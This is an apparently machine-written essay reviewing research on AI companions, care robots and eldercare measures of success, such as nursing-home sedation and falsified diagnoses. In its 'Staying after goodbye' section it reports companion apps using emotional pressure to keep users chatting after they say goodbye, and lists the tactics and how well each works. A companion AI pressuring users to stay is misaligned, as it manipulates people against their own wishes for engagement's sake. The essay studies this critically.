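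Psychologists define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. Suppose a nurse who has moved to a new city wants to spend four evenings a week with friends but manages only one. She could narrow the gap from three evenings to one by joining a choir and having company on three evenings, or by chatting with a companion app every night and coming to want only two evenings of company. A companion app could reduce her loneliness by helping her connect with people or by making their absence easier to bear.

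If a user's loneliness score falls right after a fifteen-minute chat with a companion app, she has had a pleasant conversation, but hardly anything in her social life can have changed. The chat might give her the nerve to ask a colleague to dinner, or it might make staying in more comfortable. The immediate score doesn't show which, so researchers have to measure her loneliness again after the good mood has faded, record how much time she spends with people, and compare her with similar people who didn't use a companion app.

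### Relief after a conversation

The evidence for short-term relief from loneliness is fairly good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 with doing nothing and did not clearly change with YouTube. The two drops were similar, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so the experiment can't establish that a chatbot works as well as a stranger.

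The relief seems to be more than distraction. In a larger experiment, the researchers instructed the same language model to act either as a caring companion or as a formal assistant that showed no emotion. The companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1. Most of the difference was associated with how heard people felt, which they rated at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. People usually look to friends for this feeling, so the companion may supply part of what lonely people are missing.

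The relief may not last. In a week-long experiment, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after. Average loneliness was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after. People also arrived a little less lonely each day, as they would if the benefit built up, but loneliness fell about as fast in a comparison group that only answered the daily questions. In the 2026 review, De Freitas accordingly describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

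Based on these results, the nurse would feel better at ten o'clock each night but be about as lonely the next evening as she would have been without the app. The temporary relief could still be worth having, unless it kept her from seeking the company of other people.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked for effects on people's relationships. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve sitting alone and typing, so a difference between the groups would have to come from something more specific to the companion.

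Among the 155 people who finished, the researchers found no significant difference in loneliness, in social health (a broad scale covering friendships, family and belonging), or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. This counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion will either damage or improve an ordinary person's social life.

After one week, the Replika users wanted company more than the people playing word games did. They averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of how much they wanted support, company or someone to talk to at that moment, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The difference was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the end of the third. If a companion app made the absence of other people easier to bear by reducing the wish for company, this score should have fallen. Perhaps talking to Replika reminded people of the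 company they lacked.

The app also did not prove hard to give up. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those in the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. But researchers had paid these people to try a companion. Someone who seeks one out at a bad time in their life may respond differently.

Guingrich and Graziano summarize a four-week experiment in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT every day. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Both changes would be expected if a companion makes it easier to be without other people, but everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so they might have happened anyway.

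There is also some evidence that a companion can help people connect. De Freitas cites a six-week study of students in which a companion designed for wellbeing reduced loneliness and made users feel more connected to their university. The comparison group received no app, so some of the benefit may come from getting any kind of attention. Earlier research on companion robots for older people had mixed results.

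### A year on Character.AI

Three weeks may be too short for a companion app to change how someone spends their evenings. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far chatting had become part of users' daily lives, how much users treated the characters as companions, and how much they confided in them.

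Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People who chatted intensively at the start also used the characters more for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason for using the app. Those whose use stayed high had lower wellbeing at the second survey, after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing at the first.

The researchers attribute this mainly to social displacement, in which people turn to a machine with time or needs that once led them to other people. They tested this in two steps. People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the effect of use on wellbeing through time with others, which is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02 standard deviations.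 Among 100 people ranked by wellbeing, that would move someone in the middle down about one place.

The word "mainly" is too strong. After the researchers accounted for time with people, intensive use was still associated with wellbeing 0.06 standard deviations lower. They set this remainder aside because it was not statistically significant, but it is more than twice the size of the part that displacement explains. Three of the six wellbeing questions also ask about loneliness, belonging and social support, so someone who sees less of their friends will tend to score lower on them almost by definition.

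Another problem is that about 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could observe, but they couldn't know how the missing heavy users were doing.

They also measured time with people only in the second survey, so the study can't show which came first. A man whose friends have moved away may have more free evenings and fill them with Character.AI. An earlier survey by much the same team, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say that they mainly used the app for companionship, and users who said so had lower wellbeing. Intensive use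 in general went with higher wellbeing, so time spent chatting doesn't seem to be the problem in itself.

### Does loneliness come first?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The repeated surveys let them check whether a rise in chatbot use tended to come before a rise in loneliness, after it, or both.

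The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier afterward. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that lonely people turn to AI, which may then make them lonelier. This vicious circle is plausible, but the evidence for each half comes from a different measure. The broader measure alone gives no clear sign that chatbots do harm. In an earlier version of the abstract, Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

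Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found similarly mixed results on Reddit. They compared Replika users' posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum, and matched these users with similar people who used other AI tools or none. The Replika users wrote more about other people afterward, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can't rule out that some other event caused the change. A person whose marriage ends in March and who downloads Replika in April would probably have written sadder posts in May anyway. In interviews with 18 users, the researchers heard that companions had given people confidence for real conversations but had also made it easier to withdraw from them.

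### Two weeks without AI

An experiment can get around the question of which came first, AI use or loneliness, by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

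Of these people, 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for work or other productive tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not looking for a companion. Yet loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations more, and people also felt better supported. Time spent working did not change significantly.

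Some participants' comments suggest why. They described asking relatives for recipes and talking ideas over with colleagues. Suppose a woman used to phone her mother to ask how long to roast a leg of lamb, and they spent most of the call talking about her nephew's exams and her mother's hip. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she loses that conversation but doesn't miss it, because she never thought of the call as company. An assistant can therefore displace contact just by being useful, even if it has no name, face or caring manner. However, only about 8% of the two-week group explicitly described turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

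The drop in loneliness is small, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly, whereas they improved when Castelo and colleagues blocked the internet on people's phones. Two weeks later, after people could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations, but almost 30% of the original participants had stopped answering.

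There are other reasons for caution. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have been inclined to notice benefits. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded people who relied on it too heavily to accept the offer, and they might have gained more from the break or found it much harder.

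### A chatbot or a fellow student

Giving up AI helps only if there are people to turn to. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested what happens when lonely people get a person instead of a chatbot (*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 2026). They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

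Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the daily sentence. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Li had expected Sam to do about as well as the student. The researchers had built Sam on findings about what makes relationships work.

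De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Both could have biased the comparison in the human's favor. But meeting in person is also something a fellow student can offer and a chatbot can't, as is saying hello in the lecture hall or introducing someone to friends. If that accounts for the difference, it would be wrong to discount it as a flaw in the experiment.

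The result applies most directly to students, who have hundreds of possible friends within walking distance. A housebound man of eighty can't easily get a daily text from a willing stranger, so his realistic alternative to a chatbot may be the journal.

### Staying after goodbye

Companion app companies earn most of their money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. Some users say goodbye before closing the chatbot, which lets the app detect that they are about to leave. They did so in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones.

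The researchers tested six companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used emotional pressure.

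To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five kinds of pressure copied from the apps, and each person could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

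| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressuring replies in the apps | Average seconds spent afterward | Wish to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 70 |
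| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 46 |

The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", was also among the mildest. It kept people six times as long as the friendly farewell, and people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral reply. Pleading and grabbing put people off, so a company that watched for complaints would drop those tactics and keep the most effective one.

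People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. In 250 conversations where people wrote back after a pressuring reply, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite when they replied. Kleinberg and colleagues' moreish videos work in a similar way, keeping people watching after their reflective self has decided to stop.

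The researchers suggest that apps actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but the audit can't show that anyone designed them to. On Character.AI and two of the other apps, the companions were popular characters chosen at random, and Character.AI's users write many of its characters. Some of the clinginess may be what a user wanted from a jealous character. Training a model on engagement could also have produced this behavior without anyone intending it, much as training on hearts led Meta's assistant to say "bye".

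An extra 82 seconds would hardly keep anyone from seeing a friend. De Freitas proposes that repeated appeals could do more harm, because a companion that seems to suffer triggers people's urge to look after others. Someone who looks after an app may then feel less urge to look after a brother or a neighbor. This is still conjecture. In the experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but they had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes and may have felt they owed it nothing.

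### Where the studies disagree

In the 15-minute experiment, a chatbot and a stranger brought similar relief, but over two weeks a fellow student helped and a chatbot didn't. Both results can be right. The first experiment measured how people felt as a conversation ended, when any good listener may help. The second measured loneliness over a longer period, in which a fellow student could become an acquaintance, unlike the stranger in the short experiment, whose contact with the participant ended with the chat.

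The trial that gave people Replika is harder to reconcile with the one that took ChatGPT away. Three weeks of Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, while two weeks without AI reduced it. This may be partly due to sample size, since a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group could easily miss an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Habit may also play a part. Someone who has just received a companion still phones her mother, while someone who has relied on an assistant for two years may have stopped. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer. It did not fall more among those who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day, which counts against the idea that AI mainly takes up time people would otherwise spend together.

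An experiment provides moderately good evidence that general assistants displace some human contact. The evidence for companion apps is weaker and comes mostly from surveys. The average effects are small in both cases, but some of the people who grow most attached to an AI companion may give up nearly all human company.

None of this shows that companion apps make people want less company. The one trial that measured this found a brief increase. But the nurse could still want four evenings a week with friends and do less to arrange them. Loneliness is unpleasant, which pushes people to seek company. If a chat eases her loneliness every night at ten, she may never be lonely enough to join the choir. Her scores after each chat would look good, and a survey would show that she wanted as much company as before.

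To test this, researchers could repeat the deactivation experiment with people who have used a companion app for a year or more. They would need to ask participants in the early evening, before the chat, how much company they want as well as how much they have. They would also need to plan for participants who do worse, since some may have nobody else to talk to.

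## Eldercare where calm and safety count as success

People who use companion apps can usually say whether they feel lonely and can delete the app, but many care home residents can do neither. Take the father whose two sons quarreled over who should look after him. Suppose he has dementia and now lives in a care home, where he tries the front door every evening and asks to go home. The staff log each attempt as an episode of agitation.

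An aide could walk around the garden with him after supper, a doctor could prescribe something that makes him sleepy, or he could give up because nobody ever opens the door. Any of these might bring the count down to one a week, and the log would look the same.

The staff who record residents' agitation also have an easier evening when there is less of it. A man who dozes in a chair needs less staff time than one who paces, and his sons have more pleasant visits. Staff and family can rate him as better in good faith, because calm looks like contentment and often is. But a resident with advanced dementia can't correct the record, and a frail resident with a clear mind may not want to annoy the people who take her to the toilet. Safety records have a similar bias, since staff write down every fall but not the walks that residents missed.

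Calm is still a reasonable goal. Agitation is often a sign of pain, fear or boredom, and a man who stops shouting because a dentist has treated his tooth is better off.

### Where the 95% figure came from

ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot with a screen, made by Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations, gives reminders, offers games and encourages people to call their families. In August 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would continue providing ElliQ after a pilot with more than 800 people. ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), an item from a senior living trade association, reported a "95% reduction in loneliness" and cited unpublished data.

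A month later, Fortune (2023) reported that, according to the agency's acting director, 95% of users had said their loneliness fell. That is a very different claim, because if 95 out of 100 people each went from 50 to 49 on a loneliness scale, average loneliness would fall by about 2%.

The figure probably comes from a survey by the robot's maker. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's website from the same month, reports that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents". The post doesn't mention New York, so the link is inferred from the date and the number. The company offered the survey to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. If none of the other 105 felt less lonely, the share of all 278 who did would be 60%. The company didn't survey anyone who had given up on the robot within the first month.

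The survey had one item on whether people felt less lonely with the robot. To answer, they had to remember how lonely they were before it arrived and judge what made the difference. The post mentions no earlier measurement and no comparison group. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, a paper written partly by company staff, reports that the robot itself asked users the questions. Some people may have been reluctant to tell a companion that it hadn't helped.

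Even the percentage is uncertain. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* describes a study, also of 173 users, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely. Perhaps the company counted a wider range of answers as agreement. The Robot Report adds that 56% reported an increase in their connections, which is closer to what a lonely person lacks.

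ElliQ may still work. Fortune also reports that New York's users interacted with it 33.6 times a day on average, so many of them evidently found some use for it. However, the robot starts many of the exchanges, and some people found its prompting annoying or patronizing. The survey can't show how much less lonely anyone became, or whether they would have become less lonely without the robot. Researchers in Texas were still recruiting older adults to try it in October 2026 (UTMB, 2026).

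### A randomized trial in Tokyo

Murayama and Takase's 2025 trial of a different robot, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, provides better evidence. They recruited people in and around Tokyo who were at least 65, lived alone and felt lonely. They randomly assigned 73 of them either to have a small robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks or to go without one, and 68 finished. The average age was 82, and all but four were women.

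The researchers measured loneliness before and after with 20 questions, scored from 20 to 80. These participants managed a full-length scale, although the makers of ElliQ had considered the alternatives to their own short survey too complex for their users. Average loneliness fell from 41.2 to 37.4 with the robot and from 39.3 to 38.9 without it. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that loneliness fell 3.1 points more in the robot group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.9. A five-question score for general wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 25, also rose 1.9 points more in that group.

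The benefit is real but modest. When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase treated a 7-point difference as meaningful. The comparison group received nothing, and participants knew whether they had a robot. The security company SECOM, which helped provide the service, paid for the study, and its staff handed out the questionnaires.

A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that people wrote most of the robot's conversation. Participants left voice messages, trained operators worked in shifts to write replies day and night, and the robot read them aloud. Family members could also send messages through it. Murayama and Takase expect the findings to carry over to automated robots, but some participants said the conversations felt authentic because people wrote the replies, so the trial may have tested human company delivered by a machine.

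Participants' other contacts with friends and family stayed at about 37 a month in both groups, so the robot relieved some loneliness without visibly increasing or reducing their social contact. But the trial was too small to rule out a change of seven or eight contacts a month in either direction.

### The robot seal

PARO is a furry robot shaped like a baby seal that moves its head and flippers and makes sounds when someone strokes or talks to it. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. These residents often can't complete a twenty-question loneliness questionnaire, so trials tend to rely on what caregivers see.

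In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) pooled agitation results from four trials of the PARO robotic seal, with 484 people in total. The effect was *g* = 0.32, where *g* is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual scores. At that size, the average resident with the seal would be calmer than about 63% of residents without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.71, so the trials are compatible with either a substantial benefit or none. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

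The pooled effect on quality of life was 0.15, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.71, across five trials, some of which used robots other than PARO. In one of the PARO trials, people at a day center had a slightly lower quality of life with the seal than without it.

An earlier analysis, *Pet Robot Intervention for People with Dementia* (Leng et al., 2019), was more encouraging about calm. It pooled the randomized trials available at the time and found that agitation fell significantly but quality of life did not improve significantly. A home that tracked only agitation would have counted the robots as a success. It may have been right, because quality of life is harder to measure in someone with dementia than shouting is, and a small number of trials can easily miss an improvement. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (Romeo, Conti and Di Nuovo, 2025) compared 16 reviews of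 robots for people with cognitive decline and found the most consistent benefits in emotional response and social interaction. Results for agitation and quality of life were mixed or not significant.

Results also depend on who observes the resident. In the largest PARO trial, Moyle and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference in agitation between the seal and usual care on a standard caregiver questionnaire. When researchers coded videos of the same residents, they saw less agitation and more pleasure with the seal.

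Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) also measured the effect on staff in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*. They randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to put PARO, the robotic seal, on a table in the common room for an hour either once or three times a week. Staff announced the seal and then kept out of the way. After a month, caregivers rated how severe residents' symptoms were and how much of a burden they found those symptoms. Burden fell by 3.29 points more in the homes with three weekly sessions, a statistically significant difference. Severity also fell by 1.98 points more in those homes, but that difference was not statistically significant.

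The results don't show that the seal helped only the staff. Scores improved by about 5.5% of the range on both the burden scale, which goes up to 60, and the severity scale, which goes up to 36. The trial ended early because of the pandemic, with 85 residents, and was too small to separate the two effects. The same caregivers gave both ratings and knew how often the seal was used. If having an hour to themselves improved their mood, they may have rated the residents more favorably too.

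### Sedation and the hidden count

A drug can quiet a resident without anyone finding out what was wrong. Antipsychotics, which treat illnesses such as schizophrenia, can also sedate people. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia and warns that they may increase the risk of death in older people who have it. For *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed 40 federal inspections of nursing homes and found that some homes had given the drugs to residents whose behavior did not endanger anyone.

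One home in Pennsylvania medicated a woman over 100 because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies". Another, in Virginia, drugged a woman for yelling at night, although her family said she made noise when staff were slow to answer her call light. It also medicated a man who kept climbing back into bed after staff put him in his wheelchair.

In several cases, staff knew of a gentler solution. One woman hated the spray of the shower and was much calmer when an aide poured water over her from a cup, but the home gave her antipsychotics and nobody wrote the cup into her care plan. At another home, a doctor raised a man's dose because he seemed more agitated, and he turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from the hospital singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose. A director of nursing told inspectors, "Medication is fastest and easiest."

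These drugs can be justified. The American Psychiatric Association accepts them in dementia when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient, and only after other approaches have failed. The inspector general picked the 40 inspections deliberately, so they don't show how common the abuse is. HHS OIG's *Nationwide Analysis of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* announces a study that should give a better idea.

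The government already had a measure intended to discourage this kind of sedation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs, publishes the percentage of each home's long-term residents who receive antipsychotics. The percentage counts toward the home's star rating, which families use to choose a home. CMS excludes residents with schizophrenia to avoid penalizing homes for proper treatment.

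If 80 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, its rate is 80%. If staff then write "schizophrenia" in the records of 79 of those 80, the calculation covers only the other 21 residents, one of whom takes the drugs. The rate falls to about 5%, even though every resident still gets the same pills.

Something close to this happened. In HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), staff at one home describe adding the diagnosis to residents' records while the home's reported rate dropped from more than 80% to 5% within a few years. Schizophrenia usually begins in the teens or young adulthood, but one medical director diagnosed it in a 77-year-old without seeing the patient. Elsewhere, the electronic records alerted nurses to any resident who had the drug but not the diagnosis. At two homes, company officials reportedly told staff that more than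 200 conditions, including epilepsy and alcoholism, came under a "schizophrenia umbrella".

The drug changes the person, while the false diagnosis of schizophrenia keeps the sedation from counting against the home. The home can then have quiet corridors and a good rating for avoiding sedation. The false diagnosis can also harm the resident directly, because staff may mistake signs of an infection for schizophrenia, and a later doctor may believe the diagnosis. Some families learned of it only from the inspectors.

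The practice was not new. An earlier HHS OIG report found that the number of residents whose nursing homes reported them as having schizophrenia, without a matching diagnosis in insurance records, rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019.

CMS has since fixed part of the measure. Its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that the new version also uses insurance claims to find prescriptions and to check reported schizophrenia diagnoses. The national rate is 16.98% by the new method and 14.64% by the old one. The change took effect on January 28, 2026, according to California's Department of Health Care Services.

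A false diagnosis is now harder to use, but it might still pass the check if a doctor also puts it on the bill. *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure*, a guide for nursing homes in the trade magazine *Provider*, describes a side effect of the new measure. If a resident comes back from the hospital with a prescription the home doesn't want, and the pharmacy fills it before staff can cancel it, the resident counts against the home without ever taking a pill. A home could also still lower its rate by switching to a different sedating drug that the measure doesn't count.

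### Help that rewards helplessness

Kind, attentive care can also narrow what a person does. The psychologists Margret Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl studied this in *The Dependency-Support Script in Institutions* (1992) and related work. Observers watched older people with their caregivers and recorded what each did and how the other responded. Staff usually helped at once when residents acted helpless during washing or dressing, but mostly ignored residents who managed by themselves. Baltes and Wahl called the pattern of helping in response to helplessness the dependency-support script, and they found it in private homes as well as in institutions.

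Suppose a woman needs twelve minutes to button her cardigan, and nobody talks to her while she does it. If she holds out her arms instead, an aide dresses her in four minutes and asks about her grandchildren, in what may be her longest conversation of the morning. Neither of them intends her to stop being able to dress herself, but after some months without practice her fingers may be too stiff for the buttons, even though her record would show quicker mornings and less frustration throughout.

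Baltes saw that acting dependent was an effective way for residents to get company. This differs from learned helplessness, in which someone stops trying because nothing they do makes a difference. Accepting help can also be a healthy adaptation to old age, as when a resident lets someone do her buttons so she can save her strength for the choir. Dependence becomes a problem when acting helpless is the only way she can get anyone to come to her room.

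Baltes, Neumann and Zank (1994) trained caregivers to encourage self-care, and residents then did more for themselves. Self-care takes more time in the morning, so a home that judges its aides by how fast they finish will tend to undo the training.

Machines could do the same. A pill reminder helps someone who would forget, but it may discourage someone who would have remembered. In the Tokyo trial, a 72-year-old man told Murayama and Takase that he already knew his schedule but that the reminders still helped. It is unclear whether he would know it as well after five years of reminders.

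### A plant to look after

The best-known experiment on giving nursing home residents more control took place in Connecticut. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin described it in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976). They chose two floors and randomly assigned each a treatment. On one floor, the administrator told the 47 residents what they could decide for themselves, such as how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. Each resident could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two nights to see a film. On the other floor, the administrator emphasized to the 44 residents how well the staff would take care of them. They also got a plant and a film, but nurses watered the plants and the staff assigned the night.

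Three weeks later, 48% of the residents with more responsibility said they felt happier, compared with 25% of the others. Nurses who didn't know about the two treatments judged that 93% of the first group had improved overall and that 71% of the second had become more debilitated. When the researchers held a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, ten people from the first group entered and one from the second.

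Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months. Seven of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30%). They called this difference highly significant in their 1977 follow-up, but they had miscalculated. Their 1978 erratum reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74, which means that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Popular accounts still often say that looking after a plant extended people's lives.

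Even the corrected figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the residents as 91 separate cases when the researchers assigned only two floors. A better nurse or a bad winter of flu on one floor would have affected everyone there. The mortality result is therefore weak evidence. The short-term results have the same problem, but they are more persuasive because several measures agree, including the jelly beans, which didn't depend on a nurse's opinion.

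Later research is consistent with this but doesn't settle the question. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Motivation, and Well-Being in Later Life* (Tang, Wang and Guerrien, 2020) found that older people whose need for autonomy was better satisfied tended to report higher wellbeing. Most such research is correlational. A woman who is mobile and clear-headed can decide more for herself and also has more to be cheerful about, so the correlation would exist even if autonomy had no effect on wellbeing.

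### Watching over people at home

Many older people want to stay out of care homes, and their families often buy technology to make living at home safer. Motion sensors can show that someone hasn't got up, door sensors can show that they went out at night, and a GPS tracker can show where they went. Families usually judge these systems by whether anything bad happens, so they can easily overlook what the person stops doing.

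Say a woman of 84 walks for ten hours a week and falls once every 200 hours, or about 2.6 times a year. Her daughter gets an alert whenever she leaves the house and phones to ask if she is all right, and after a while the woman finds it simpler to stay in. She now walks two hours a week and falls about once every two years. Her falls have dropped by 80%, although walking is no safer than before. Even if she weakens until each hour of walking is twice as dangerous, she will still fall 60% less often than she did at first.

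She might reasonably accept that bargain after a broken hip, but it matters whether she or her daughter makes the choice. *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking* (Berridge and Wetle, 2020) reports interviews with older people and their adult children. The children were keener on the technology and thought they could talk their parents into it. They also underestimated how well their parents could understand it.

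The gain in safety can be smaller than families hope. In a British trial with 2,600 people who needed social care, remote alarms and sensors did not significantly reduce hospital admissions over a year (Steventon and colleagues, 2013). Data are also useless unless someone acts on them. The makers of the robot ElliQ found that doctors had no time for detailed daily reports about its users.

Monitoring can also give people freedom. A tracker may let a man with early dementia walk to the shops alone when his wife would otherwise lock the door, and a fall alarm may let someone stay in her own house. For the father who tries the front door every evening, a garden gate with a sensor could be much better than a sedative. His family could compare the two by recording how often he goes outside as well as how often he falls.

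### Is robot company better than none?

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against robot companions in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argue that older people need others to care about them and recognize them, which a robot can't do. In their view, someone who feels loved by a robot is mistaken, and designers who encourage the mistake are deceiving a vulnerable person. They add that robots would probably reduce human contact, because homes under pressure to save money would use them to replace staff. Even a cleaning robot could reduce contact if it replaced the one person who stopped to chat.

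The argument about deception is the weaker of the two. Russell Blackford (2012), in *Robots and Reality*, replied that any duty to see the world accurately still leaves room for harmless make-believe. The woman in Pennsylvania, for example, had comforting beliefs about dolls that couldn't love her, and the people who wronged her were the ones who drugged her for it. A resident who strokes a robot seal and thinks it is pleased to see her seems no worse off. But she might be worse off if she turned down her sister's visit because she thought the seal might miss her.

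Defenders of robots also argue that residents often have no other company. A resident who spends the afternoon alone would gain from an hour with PARO, even if an hour with her sister would be better, and it would be cruel to withhold it for the sake of a visit that isn't going to happen. This is a convincing reason to give her PARO today, but a less convincing reason for a home to buy robots, because buying them can affect how much human company residents get. Inoue and colleagues designed their trial so that staff stayed out of the sessions, and they presented PARO partly as a response to Japan's shortage of care workers.

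*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study in which older people in London and Osaka liked the idea of a companion robot but shared the worry that it might replace human contact. Kim and Jeon conclude that robots should add to human care, not replace it. A home could check whether it is following that advice by recording how many minutes a day staff spend with each resident, before the seal arrives and again a year later.

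## Lowered expectations and how to tell them from a good simpler life

The father with dementia may stop trying the front door because he has come to like the care home, or because he has given up on leaving. He might report the same satisfaction in both cases.

Lower expectations raise a score because people judge their lives against a standard. Suppose a woman answers 5 out of 10 when her life is as good as she expects, and adds or subtracts a point for each step above or below that. Her circumstances are at step 4 and she expects step 7, so she answers 2. Her answer would rise to 5 if her circumstances improved by three steps or if her expectations fell by three.

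Higher expectations can pull a score down in the same way. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and the longest lives in India, but its people report the most illness. In Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, people report very little. Americans report even higher rates of the same illnesses. A government that trusted these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three. Presumably people with schooling and good clinics learn to notice problems that others take for granted.

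### The fox and the grapes

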